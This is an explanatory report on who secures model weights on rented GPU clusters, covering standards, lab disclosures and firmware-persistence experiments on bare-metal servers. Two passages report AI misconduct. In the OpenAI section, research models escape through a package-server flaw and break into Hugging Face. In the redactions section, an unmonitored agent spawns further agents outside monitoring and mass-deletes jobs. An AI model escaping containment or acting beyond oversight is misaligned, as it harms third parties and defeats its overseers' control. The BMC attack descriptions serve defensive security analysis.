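Most readers will take the word "media" in an erasure control to mean disks. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, points out that malicious firmware can survive even when a disk is replaced. It also warns that the next tenant may be able to read data left in a GPU's memory if nobody clears it properly. A provider could erase every disk and mark the control as complete without fixing either problem.

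Fixing a security flaw involves finding it, testing the update and installing it within a time limit. On managed Kubernetes, labeling this work "shared" doesn't specify who tests the update with a training job or who sets the time limit. If each side allows itself 30 days, a flaw could stay unpatched for 60 days without either side missing its deadline.

Logging is the easiest requirement to satisfy on paper. If the provider records changes to the cluster and the customer records logins, both have logged events, even if nobody recorded who read a checkpoint. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to keep chain-of-custody records for data, from its arrival until it influences a model's weights. This is sensible, but on bare metal the operator can't keep these records alone, because the customer controls the operating system and its logs.

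Following NIST's definition of a hybrid control would prevent most of these gaps, because it requires a responsible party for each part of the control. The gaps appear when a provider fills in the matrix without dividing the control into parts.

### Matrices from the cloud, ISO and payment card industries

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, maintains the Cloud Controls Matrix, now in its fourth major version. Providers fill in an accompanying questionnaire, stating for each control whether the provider owns it, the customer owns it or the two share it. A separate column is for the customer's responsibilities. Customers need this information to see how a shared control is divided, but providers can leave the column empty.

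The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, released in July 2025 with 243 controls, distinguishes five parties: cloud providers, model providers, application providers, companies that offer orchestration services between models and applications, and customers. Under the matrix, a lab that trains on a rented cluster is a model provider, and the company that owns the cluster is a cloud provider. The Alliance has since released version 1.1 and written implementation guidelines for application providers. The guidelines on audit policy include clear roles, a defined chain of approval and a review at least once a year. Separate guidelines help, but two companies that each follow their own could still leave a task that neither performs.

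ISO/IEC 27017, an international standard with guidance on cloud security, is looser. Under a clause on shared roles in its 2015 edition, the provider and customer should allocate responsibilities to identified parties, document them and communicate them, but the two companies can choose the document's format.

The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS (version 4.0.1, June 2024), is stricter. A provider must tell customers, on request, which requirements it meets, which the customer must meet and which they share. Customers must also keep their own record of the division. Either side can therefore fail an audit for not documenting who is responsible for what, a sanction that the other matrices mostly lack. Because PCI DSS protects card data, a lab can't invoke it for model weights, but the lab can copy the rule into its contract with the cloud provider.

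### Controls that don't fit a training cluster

Even a perfectly completed matrix covers only the controls in the underlying standard. In a February 2026 gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation examined whether those controls suit a site that trains frontier models. Its survey included SP 800-53 and two other NIST security frameworks, NIST's framework for AI risk, ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit standard and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrices. The think tank examined each standard's assumptions about data-centre architecture, where defenders can enforce rules and what they can see, and then where those assumptions fail in a training cluster. Because the analysis compares only documents, it can identify missing requirements but can't show how well any real cluster is protected.

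The Foundation for American Innovation's main finding is that existing standards weren't designed for AI training, though many of their controls still apply. The standards don't define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets, and they don't adequately cover checkpoint integrity or access. They also have gaps around accelerator fabrics, which offer no point for inspecting traffic, and around the management network that controls the baseboard management controllers (BMCs).

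Until a dedicated standard exists, the think tank recommends starting with NIST's high-impact set of controls and documenting where the fabric and management network need different ones. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and the management network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive category. It also recommends response plans for events such as weight theft and checkpoint tampering.

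The analysis assumes a single owner and a single tenant, so the same organisation can follow all of this advice. When a lab rents a cluster, it decides who may read a checkpoint, but the provider often runs the storage software, and only the provider can secure the BMC network. Incident response is even harder to divide. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that isolating suspicious machines is costly because it interrupts training. On a rented cluster, the provider might notice the intruder while the lab pays for the lost computing time, so the contract should specify who can order a shutdown.

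### The SL5 overlay

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the SL5 standard. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, which means it repeats selected controls from SP 800-53 and adds stricter guidance or fills in details left blank there. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

The draft's central idea is the weight enclave, an isolated part of the network for the systems that read the weights. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only tested and signed code. Hardware limits how much data can leave it, so that stealing the weights over the network would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. The accelerators must be able to prevent the host machine from reading their memory.

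Almost all of these duties fall on "the organization". Thiergart and colleagues assign some work to chip makers, such as protection against tampering during design and manufacture, but they don't divide the rest between a lab and the operator of its data centre. The two would have to agree on a division themselves, such as the lab setting the bandwidth limit to suit the size of its model and the operator installing the hardware.

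Under the physical access rules, anyone without the highest of five clearance levels, including vendors, needs an escort to enter the protected area, and two people with that clearance must be present at all times. In a rented building, the provider's technicians normally replace failed parts, so the lab would have to vet them to the same level as its own weight custodians or escort them on every visit. Large training runs fail several times a day, as Meta's did. Many of these failures need no visit, but escorts could still be needed often.

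A responsibility matrix would fit naturally in the draft under one of the NIST controls it repeats, which requires purchase contracts to identify who is responsible for security. The guidance Thiergart and colleagues add to this control concerns accelerators and shielded racks, and doesn't mention hosting. Data centre operators take part in the task force, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, so a later version of the draft could draw on their knowledge to divide the responsibilities.

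None of the three controls in the table above appears in version 0.1, which has no sections on media protection or audit logging and omits the control on fixing flaws. These omissions matter less because the complete standard is meant to build on IL6, which the *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. IL6 includes FedRAMP's High baseline, which contains the ordinary controls on erasure, patching and logs.

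### NIST's work on AI

NIST is developing AI overlays too, but has made less progress on rented clusters. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned use cases, including one for AI developers, and mentions model weights as a component to protect. (NIST changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the project's name in October 2026, following an executive order on terminology.) NIST had hoped to issue a public draft of the first overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. A year later, the newest document on the project's page was still an annotated outline from January.

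The outline in NIST (2026) deals with predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will need maintenance. It covers models on an organisation's own premises and in a third party's cloud, and assumes that the organisation has already implemented NIST's moderate set of controls. It isn't aimed at a developer that stores frontier weights on another company's servers. The overlay for AI developers might eventually address that case, although NIST's overlays are voluntary.

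Guo and Tomlinson address the rental problem more directly in their July 2026 draft, which compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers. They describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators have to protect the data centre from malicious tenants. The model owner and the operator are separate parties in this description, as they are when a lab rents its infrastructure.

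Guo and Tomlinson's main technical proposal is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated, even from the data centre's operator, while a program uses it. They also suggest limiting how fast data can leave high-security sites. These measures would reduce how much a model owner has to trust the operator, but Guo and Tomlinson don't say who should configure and check them. They conclude that AI data centres lack established security standards, and they offer the draft as groundwork for future guidelines.

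### The EU code of practice

European law is clearer about who is responsible. The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how to do this. Developers can sign the code to help demonstrate compliance.

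Signatories must define which attackers they aim to withstand, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. They commit to keeping a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypting those weights in storage and in transit, and restricting physical access to data centres. The chapter recommends confidential computing where appropriate. These duties continue until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

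The code makes no exception for weights on a third party's machines, and it sets no separate duties for the company that owns those machines. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, but as developers of their own models, so their commitments don't cover a customer's weights. A lab that rents its cluster is therefore responsible for safeguards it doesn't control and for copies of the weights it may not know about, such as those in a provider's backups. To keep an accurate register, the lab needs its provider to disclose where those copies are. The code gives it no right to demand this, so it has to secure that right in its contract.

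## What labs and providers disclose about dedicated clusters

The largest AI developers use private contracts with their providers to settle the questions that standards leave open. Outsiders can't read those contracts, so most public evidence about dedicated clusters comes from the labs' own descriptions of their security.

### One tenant instead of many

Renting the whole cluster removes most of the risk posed by other customers. Some risk remains because the provider may use the same monitoring system or management accounts for all its customers, and another customer may have used the machines before.

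The lab usually takes over more of the software too. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that frontier labs take bare-metal clusters, insist on "zero-trust" policies (which verify every request, wherever it comes from) and generally give the neocloud operator only read-only access. They work for SemiAnalysis, which rates GPU clouds and interviews their customers, so they are well placed to know. But they give this only one sentence, which doesn't name any lab or specify what the operator can read. Read-only access is harmless if it covers only temperatures and error counts, but if it includes the checkpoint store, it is enough to steal the model.

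The provider still controls the building and the hardware, and handles repairs. It often controls the management network too, and limiting its staff to read-only access to the operating system doesn't restrict what they can do through the baseboard management controllers (BMCs).

Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design to give any tenant access to the BMC network, because one customer on shared equipment could use it to attack another. That objection is much weaker when there is only one tenant. A lab that rents a whole site could ask to run the management network itself or to approve each use of it. It would then need its own staff for work the provider normally does, and repairs would be slower whenever a technician had to wait for approval.

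### OpenAI's research clusters

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the Microsoft Azure clusters on which the company then trained its models. OpenAI has since added other providers, so the post is now mainly of historical interest, but it gives an unusually full account of the customer's side.

OpenAI ran its research jobs on Kubernetes. It gave each job only the permissions that job needed and used automatic checks to limit containers' privileges and network access. For some riskier tasks, it added gVisor, a container runtime that provides stronger isolation. Jobs could send data only to destinations on an approved list, and OpenAI used private network links where it could to keep that list short.

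OpenAI employees requested access through an internal service, AccessManager. Several people had to approve any request for access to storage that held model weights, and the permission expired after a set time. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles to employees who might otherwise have asked for broad ones. Changes to the infrastructure's code also needed approval from several people, and an automated system restored the expected configuration with every change, usually several times a day. OpenAI allowed exceptions to its rules if other safeguards compensated for them. It also had an outside consultancy try to break into the environment.

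These measures restrict OpenAI's own employees and jobs, and any intruder who takes over their accounts. OpenAI didn't mention what Microsoft's staff could reach, although Microsoft ran many of the systems the measures depended on. OpenAI built its logins on Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and relied on Azure to authorise access to the stored weights. An intruder who controlled those services might have bypassed AccessManager. Readers therefore can't tell from the post how well the weights were protected from Microsoft, or from someone who had broken into Microsoft.

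In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in its research environment had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Nanos and colleagues, the models reached the internet through a flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages to jobs without internet access. Blocking a job's outbound traffic doesn't help much if the job can take over a service that is allowed to connect to the internet. As the customer, OpenAI was responsible for the boundary between its jobs and the internet.

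OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the changes that followed. OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload. It now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model. It redesigned its networks so that breaking into one job or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, the permissions that accounts hold all the time.

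The strictest rules applied to Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. In August, many Astra jobs were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to the new environment.

OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In its own post, OpenAI connects them more closely to the incident, saying the first pause came immediately afterward. It names no cloud provider in the post and doesn't say whether any provider had to change anything. A lab can install stronger isolation itself on bare metal, but may depend on what the provider offers if it uses a managed service.

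### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which Anthropic applies to models that might help people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By the time of the report, Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls and had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold model weights. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

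Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic describes what it requires of companies that host its models. These companies must implement equivalent controls, including multi-factor login, audit logs, protection against insiders, penetration tests and access approval. This disclosure is useful, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it checks compliance or what happens if a company doesn't comply.

Anthropic lists attacks on cloud providers among its supply chain risks. Its examples of physical attacks are office break-ins and coercion of employees, and the guards and visitor rules it describes are also for offices. It says almost nothing about the physical security of data centers, presumably because the cloud providers are responsible for it.

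Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on model weights. Anthropic doesn't divide them between itself and its providers, so the last column below is an inference from how such controls normally work.

| Control | What it is meant to stop | Likely dependence on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound data rates | Fast copying of weights | Partial: provider runs the network beyond the servers |
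| Approval by a second employee | Misuse of one person's access | Low, but it doesn't bind the provider's staff |
| Approved software only on employees' devices | Malware | None |
| Hardware security keys | Password theft | Low |
| Approved devices only | Logins from an attacker's computer | Low |
| Limits on storage locations | Copies outside approved storage | High: provider's software enforces the policy |
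| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Long use of a stolen session | High: provider runs the account system |
| Separation of networks | Movement from one system to another | Partial |
| Central monitoring | Unnoticed intrusions | Partial: only the provider can log its own layers |
| Rejection of privileged requests from unapproved networks | Use of stolen credentials elsewhere | High: provider's software checks the request |

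Most of these controls deal with theft that starts from an employee's laptop or account, which is sensible because an intruder who takes over an approved account doesn't need to attack the provider. But Anthropic doesn't present any of the ten as a defence against the provider's own staff, and at least three would fail if an intruder controlled the provider's account or policy systems.

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026 because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, retired some shared internal services, and improved its view of activity on each host. It also set its computing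 clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. OpenAI had described a similar default two years earlier.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's next risk report, says that Anthropic expects protecting weights to become harder, partly because it keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies in maturity. Anthropic serves its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. If all of them hold copies of the same weights, a thief needs to breach only one.

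The August report also covers a model that Anthropic uses only internally and considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then its strongest model available to customers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company still relies on ASL-3 protections, which aren't meant to stop the most capable state attackers. Anthropic acknowledges this limit and says no frontier developer can yet defend against such attackers.

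### Redactions and outside checks

Labs have good reason to withhold some details, since attackers would use them. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had "intentionally withheld" how it detects intruders. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company listed its ten controls again but redacted caveats on six of them and didn't identify which six. Readers can't tell whether a redacted caveat is a trivial exception or exempts an entire cluster.

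A list of controls also doesn't show how much of the infrastructure they cover. The same commentary recounts an incident, disclosed by Anthropic, in which an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that were also outside the monitoring system. Anthropic found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but anyone who had read only its description of the monitoring system would have assumed better coverage.

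Formal commitments have similar limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, and the paper warns that practice may differ.

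Outside review can help without exposing secrets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, saw unpublished material when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its finding of very low risk from automated research. A reviewer could examine a lab's clusters in the same way, though that section wasn't about weight security. The provider would have to cooperate, because the lab alone could give a reviewer access only to the layers it controls.

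### Limits on outbound data

An egress limit restricts how fast data can leave a secure environment. Because model weights are large, a limit can slow their theft while barely affecting researchers, who mostly send out small amounts of data such as text and code. In 2025, Anthropic described its egress limits as relatively unusual and experimental.

The shortest possible transfer time is the file size in bits (16 trillion for a 2 TB file) divided by the connection speed. The table gives times for a trillion-parameter model stored in three forms.

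| Outbound limit | 4-bit weights (0.5 TB) | 16-bit weights (2 TB) | Full checkpoint (14 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 7 minutes | 27 minutes | 3 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 67 minutes | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 11 hours | 44 hours | 13 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 4.6 days | 18.5 days | 130 days |

A lab should base its bandwidth limit on the smallest useful copy of the weights, because a thief who controls a server can compress them before sending them. A limit of about 6 megabits per second would make the theft of 2 TB take 30 days. If the thief first converted the weights to 4 bits, the limit would have to be about 1.5 megabits per second for the theft to still take 30 days.

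The limit has to apply to the whole environment. If each server can send 100 megabits per second, 100 servers can send 10 gigabits per second together, and the theft again takes less than half an hour. A thief could also stay under the limit and hide among legitimate traffic, so a 44-hour delay helps only if somebody notices the theft within that time. Anthropic found that setting limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions.

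Anthropic hasn't published its limits on how fast data can leave its systems. In 2025, it called them preliminary and hoped eventually to make them so low that stealing weights before detection would be very difficult. It also thought it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. But a lab that serves its model from several clouds has to send them the weights, and it can't wait weeks for each copy. It needs at least one faster route, and anyone who can approve transfers on that route can get around the limits.

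The limit's strength also depends on who enforces it. If the lab enforces it on each server, an intruder with full control of a server can turn it off. A limit at the edge of the network is harder to bypass, but on a rented cluster the provider probably runs that equipment, and its administrators could raise the limit. Neither limit stops a technician from stealing a disk, which is one reason labs encrypt disks.

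### Keys that the customer holds

CoreWeave plans to let labs keep the master key for their checkpoints on their own systems. Under this arrangement, the provider needs the lab's continuing permission to read the checkpoints. The lab takes on more responsibility for protecting its stored weights, along with a new risk, because it loses the checkpoints if it loses the key.

Customer-held keys are much less useful during training, because GPUs normally need the weights unencrypted in memory, where whoever controls the server may be able to copy them. The cluster also saves checkpoints too often for an employee to approve each use of the keys, so the lab would have to give it standing permission to use them. An intruder who took over the cluster would inherit that permission.

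### Confidential computing

Guo and Tomlinson propose confidential computing for AI data centres. It keeps a running program in a protected area of memory that the host operating system can't read. Before sending a decryption key, the lab's key server requests attestation, a signed measurement of the machine's firmware and software. If the measurement matches a version the lab has approved, the server sends the key, and the machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

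The provider still powers, cools and repairs the machine, but the lab no longer has to rely on the provider's promise not to look at its memory. The lab relies instead on the chip maker, which designs the protected area and vouches for the signatures. Amazon's Nitro design also protects customers from individual Amazon employees, but customers have to trust hardware and software that Amazon makes.

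Confidential computing suits a finished model better than one in training. A server that answers users' questions loads a fixed set of weights and does not need to send them anywhere. During training, the weights change at every step, and the cluster repeatedly writes them to storage. Thousands of GPUs exchange data derived from the weights, so protection has to cover every GPU, connection and route to storage. Encrypting the connections could also slow each step.

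Attestation also adds maintenance work. Every firmware or driver update changes the measurement, so the lab has to approve the new version before updated machines can get keys. Replacements for failed machines also have to pass the check before the run can use them. The check proves only that a machine is running approved software. A machine will still pass if that software has a flaw, or if someone with stolen credentials starts an approved job that exports the weights.

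### The dispute over Anthropic's compute providers

In late 2025, Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that an AI company's model weights can be no more secure than its compute providers. He concluded from this that Anthropic was probably breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety and security commitments.

The version of the policy then in force promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams". Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's models, and all three compete with it. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers and could alter the access logs, and that a competent team could then copy readable weights from a running machine. Habryka cited an Anthropic paper on confidential computing, which recommended measures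 that most data centres hadn't yet adopted.

Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely, and estimated a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A critic on X thought 6% was far too high, because such a theft would be a crime and would permanently damage the company. Habryka replied that Anthropic had promised to protect against this type of attacker, whether or not the attacker had much reason to try.

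Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied to all cloud environments without exception. He later said that a May 2025 change to the policy, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", addressed Habryka's concern. Another Anthropic employee agreed that the scenario was outside the policy's scope and doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

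Much of the disagreement was about who counted as an "insider". The policy defined sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people with that level of access. If the word also covered people at the providers, the number might be 2,000 to 3,000. Another participant pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an insider's account. If the exclusion covers many people, it also weakens the promise of protection against criminal groups.

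The second employee then narrowed the definition of sophisticated insiders to people authorised to access the weights themselves, and didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had that authority. This definition makes the exclusion much smaller, but it also means Anthropic has promised to resist attacks by technicians who can touch the servers but aren't authorised to access the weights. The employee guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to steal weights, but wasn't confident.

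The remaining factual question was what physical access allows an attacker to do. One commenter cited Amazon's Nitro servers and NCC Group's favourable review of them. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long history of compromising hardware, and guessed that a moderately skilled team could extract weights from a typical rack.

The two sides were partly describing different attackers. Nitro's design is good evidence that a single administrator or technician could not steal the weights, but weaker evidence that Amazon could not order a theft itself, because Amazon makes the servers, writes their firmware and controls the building. NCC Group's findings also apply only to Amazon, while Anthropic's weights are on other companies' machines too.

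Habryka's general claim is mostly right for weights that a provider's machines hold in readable form. Customer-held keys weaken it for stored copies. Confidential computing could weaken it for weights in use, although the lab would then depend on the chip maker and on how well the hardware resists physical attack. The claim also describes only an upper limit on a lab's security, because a lab with an excellent provider can still lose its weights through one of its own accounts.

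Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the disputed policy on 24 February 2026. The second employee had offered to push for clearer wording in the next version, but the risk report from the same month keeps the broad definition, under which anyone with access to systems that process weights can count as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic still lists corporate espionage among the threats it defends against and excludes sophisticated insiders. It doesn't say which group a provider's employees belong to.

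## Experiments with firmware left behind on rented bare-metal servers

A lab that rents bare-metal servers has to trust its provider, and may also have to trust the machines' previous renters. Erasing the disks between customers leaves the firmware untouched, because the BMC, boot firmware, add-in cards and DPU have their own memory chips. A customer with full control of the machine may be able to alter the contents of those chips.

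Since at least 2018, several security researchers have rented servers to test how well providers protect these layers. Such tests are better evidence than a provider's written terms because they show what happened to a particular machine. But the best-documented test covered only one provider, and the abstracts of two later studies don't state how many providers were tested. None of the researchers reported a theft of model weights.

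### What a disk wipe leaves in place

The BMC is probably the most valuable of these layers to an attacker. As HD Moore explained in *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, it has its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts. It starts as soon as the server has power and keeps running while the rest of the machine is off. Reinstalling the host operating system or replacing the disk does not affect the BMC's storage. A firmware update can also fail to remove malicious firmware if that firmware controls the update. iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in HPE's server controllers in 2021, faked the upgrade and remained installed.

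The internal channels between a server's host and its BMC have no login, according to Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products. Software that a tenant runs with administrator rights on the host can therefore send the BMC commands without its password, including one to install new firmware. The only barrier to installation is the BMC's check that the manufacturer signed the new firmware. Some BMCs don't perform this check, and attackers can bypass it on others through flaws in the existing firmware.

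An even more direct weakness in two common BMC chips became public in January 2019. The chips shipped with hardware links that let the host read and write all of the BMC's memory. Firmware can switch these links off, but Moore notes that manufacturers kept shipping affected parts for years.

An open channel between host and BMC is reasonable when one company owns the server and administers its operating system, but on rented bare metal the operating system is administered by a customer who will later return the machine.

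The BMC can also control the host. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 flaws in a widely used BMC firmware package from AMI and wrote nine working exploits for them. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how they used a compromised BMC to change how the host started and then got into its operating system without a password. They also disabled Secure Boot, which is meant to let only signed software start.

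In 2019, other researchers used HPE and Dell controllers to read the host's memory without its operating system detecting it. This matters for model weights because each server's share of a checkpoint usually passes through host memory on its way to storage.

A provider that wants to clean these layers has to do so deliberately. OpenStack is open-source software that many companies use to run clouds. An older version of OpenStack's *Security Overview* states that the bare-metal service erases local disks by default after a rental but doesn't reset the BIOS or reflash firmware (write a fresh copy of it). Providers could add those steps by customising the cleaning software. A provider that kept the default settings could truthfully promise to erase every disk and still pass the last customer's firmware on to the next customer.

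### Cloudborne

Eclypsium tested this possibility on SoftLayer, a hosting business that IBM bought in 2013 and absorbed into IBM Cloud. It named the weakness Cloudborne. The researchers chose SoftLayer partly because it used servers from Supermicro, whose BMC firmware they already knew to be vulnerable. They also looked for a data centre with only a few servers of one type, so they would have a good chance of getting the same machine twice.

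They rented a server, which took about 45 minutes to set up, and confirmed that its BMC had the latest firmware available from Supermicro. They noted the serial numbers, copied the firmware, changed one bit in a comment in a text file, and installed the altered copy. The change served only as a marker and did not affect how the BMC worked. They also created an extra BMC user with administrator rights, then returned the server to IBM.

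The researchers used a different account to rent more servers until they got the same one back, which they recognised by its serial number. IBM's cleaning process had dealt with only one of the four things they checked.

| Item on the BMC | After IBM's cleaning | Consequence for the next customer |
|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | Still present | A malicious version would have stayed too |
| Extra administrator account | Removed | None |
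| Activity logs | Still present | Can read about the previous customer's activity |
| Root password | Unchanged | A previous customer who knew it could regain control more easily |

The failure was IBM's, since only the provider handles a server between rentals. The next customer had no obvious sign that anything was wrong. Eclypsium didn't build an implant for this test or take anyone's data. Its evidence that a real attack would work was this result combined with its earlier research, in which it had installed malicious firmware on Supermicro BMCs.

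Eclypsium first told IBM about the problem on 6 September 2018. IBM acknowledged the report within days, but in October it asked the researchers to submit it again through other contact forms. Eclypsium says it told IBM in November that it planned to publish and got no reply. IBM published its advisory on 25 February 2019, one day before Eclypsium's report came out.

IBM (2019) said it now reflashed every BMC with factory firmware before giving the server to another customer, erased the BMC's logs and generated new passwords. The reflashing included BMCs that already reported up-to-date firmware, which mattered because Eclypsium's altered copy was based on the latest version, and a process that replaced only old firmware could have skipped it. Eclypsium hadn't seen any of these changes when it last looked on 16 February.

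SC Media reported that IBM's security team classified the flaw as low severity. IBM argued that a BMC's limited processing power and memory made such attacks difficult. It added that each customer's BMCs had their own private network and that it had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Eclypsium rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, on the standard severity scale. It replied that the BMC is more privileged than the host, since it can access the host's files and memory and send data to outside networks.

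Eclypsium had the better argument about what an attacker could do. An attacker could use the BMC to change how the host starts, as NVIDIA's researchers later showed, and the host is fast enough to copy terabytes of weights. The weights wouldn't have to go through the BMC, which is a weak computer and would copy them slowly. Private networks stop one customer from reaching another's BMC over the network, but they don't protect against altered firmware that is already in a server when the next customer rents it.

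IBM's low rating makes more sense as a judgement of likelihood. An attacker can't normally choose who rents a server next, and even Eclypsium needed a small pool of machines to get its own server back. An attacker who wanted a particular lab's weights would need luck, unless the lab rented so many of the provider's machines that it was likely to receive an altered one. A new cluster built for a single lab has no previous tenants, but replacements for broken servers may come from a shared pool.

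Eclypsium warned that the problem wasn't limited to IBM. John Loucaides, one of its vice-presidents, told Data Center Knowledge that the industry was effectively ignoring firmware. In *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware*, The Register noted that Eclypsium sells products for this problem, and suspected that the biggest providers already reflashed their machines. Eclypsium's test covered only one provider and one type of hardware, so it doesn't show whether they did.

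Eclypsium's later marketing also goes somewhat beyond its results. *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* lists extra user accounts among the ways to implant malicious code, although IBM's process had removed the extra account in the original test.

### Later tests of GPU clouds

Six years after Cloudborne, the security researcher Bill Demirkapi (2025) reported in *Metal-as-a-Disservice*, a talk at the DEF CON hacking conference, that the clouds that rent bare-metal servers for machine learning were vulnerable to decades-old attacks. The abstract lists hijacking the server setup process, leaving implants in firmware, intercepting network traffic and interfering with machine-learning work. Demirkapi also promised to explain how the major clouds prevent such attacks, which suggests that the problem is worse at smaller providers.

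A machine-written summary of Demirkapi's talk gives more detail about the servers, which Demirkapi rented from providers that specialise in machine learning. It lists failures in four layers:

- Changes to the boot firmware's settings persisted.
- A tenant could take over the BMC.
- Code hidden on an add-in card survived a reinstallation of the operating system.
- The network that installs software on new machines was unencrypted, which let one tenant run code on another's server.

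The summary is a useful guide to the layers involved but weak evidence for the details. If it is right, all four failures were on the provider's side. The fourth is also a different kind of problem from Cloudborne, because it affects customers using the cloud at the same time.

Michael Katchinskiy and Yakir Kadkoda also rented GPU servers, and they attacked providers from the internet as well. Their abstract of a talk for CODE BLUE, a security conference in Japan, describes what they reached from each position (Katchinskiy and Kadkoda, 2026, *Too Close to the Metal*).

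The researchers found BMCs exposed to the internet that gave access to power controls, the remote console, boot settings and firmware updates. They also found GPU monitoring data, including maps of providers' fleets, that anyone online could read without a password. From servers they had rented, they reached the InfiniBand fabric (the fast network that connects GPU servers), shared storage, the cluster's internal address directory and the server's own BMC. The provider is responsible for keeping tenants out of all of these. A lab could configure its own operating system correctly and still be exposed to another tenant who could reach the storage or the fabric.

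Neither abstract names the providers, gives the number tested or reports how they responded. The two talks therefore support the claim that some GPU clouds had these weaknesses in 2025 and 2026, but they don't show how common the weaknesses are or whether any provider that serves a frontier lab had them. Katchinskiy and Kadkoda's abstract also doesn't say whether they altered any firmware and checked that the changes survived the server's return. Cloudborne is the only one of these experiments with a fully published test of a server before and after its return.

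Lava Labs, where Katchinskiy is head of research, found more than 36,000 BMCs on the public internet with a flaw dating from 2013, according to Plumb (2026), *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management systems*. Moore measured what is probably the same flaw. Of 40,634 internet addresses that answered the standard BMC management protocol, 24,129 would send anyone who asked a scrambled version of an account's password, and an attacker could then try to guess the password offline. The protocol requires this behaviour, so no patch can remove it, and providers have to keep the BMC off the internet instead. Both counts cover servers of every kind, with no separate figure for GPU clouds.

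The only response on record to Lava's work came from NVIDIA. Lava found a flaw in DCGM Exporter, NVIDIA's software for publishing GPU monitoring data. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10 and released a fix, according to *Lava flags NVIDIA DCGM flaw exposing AI GPU servers* (Lagonsin, 2026). About 2,100 machines running the software were open to the internet, exposing data on more than 12,000 GPUs. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the flaw let attackers crash the monitoring. It didn't give them model weights, but information about a provider's GPUs would help an attacker choose a target.

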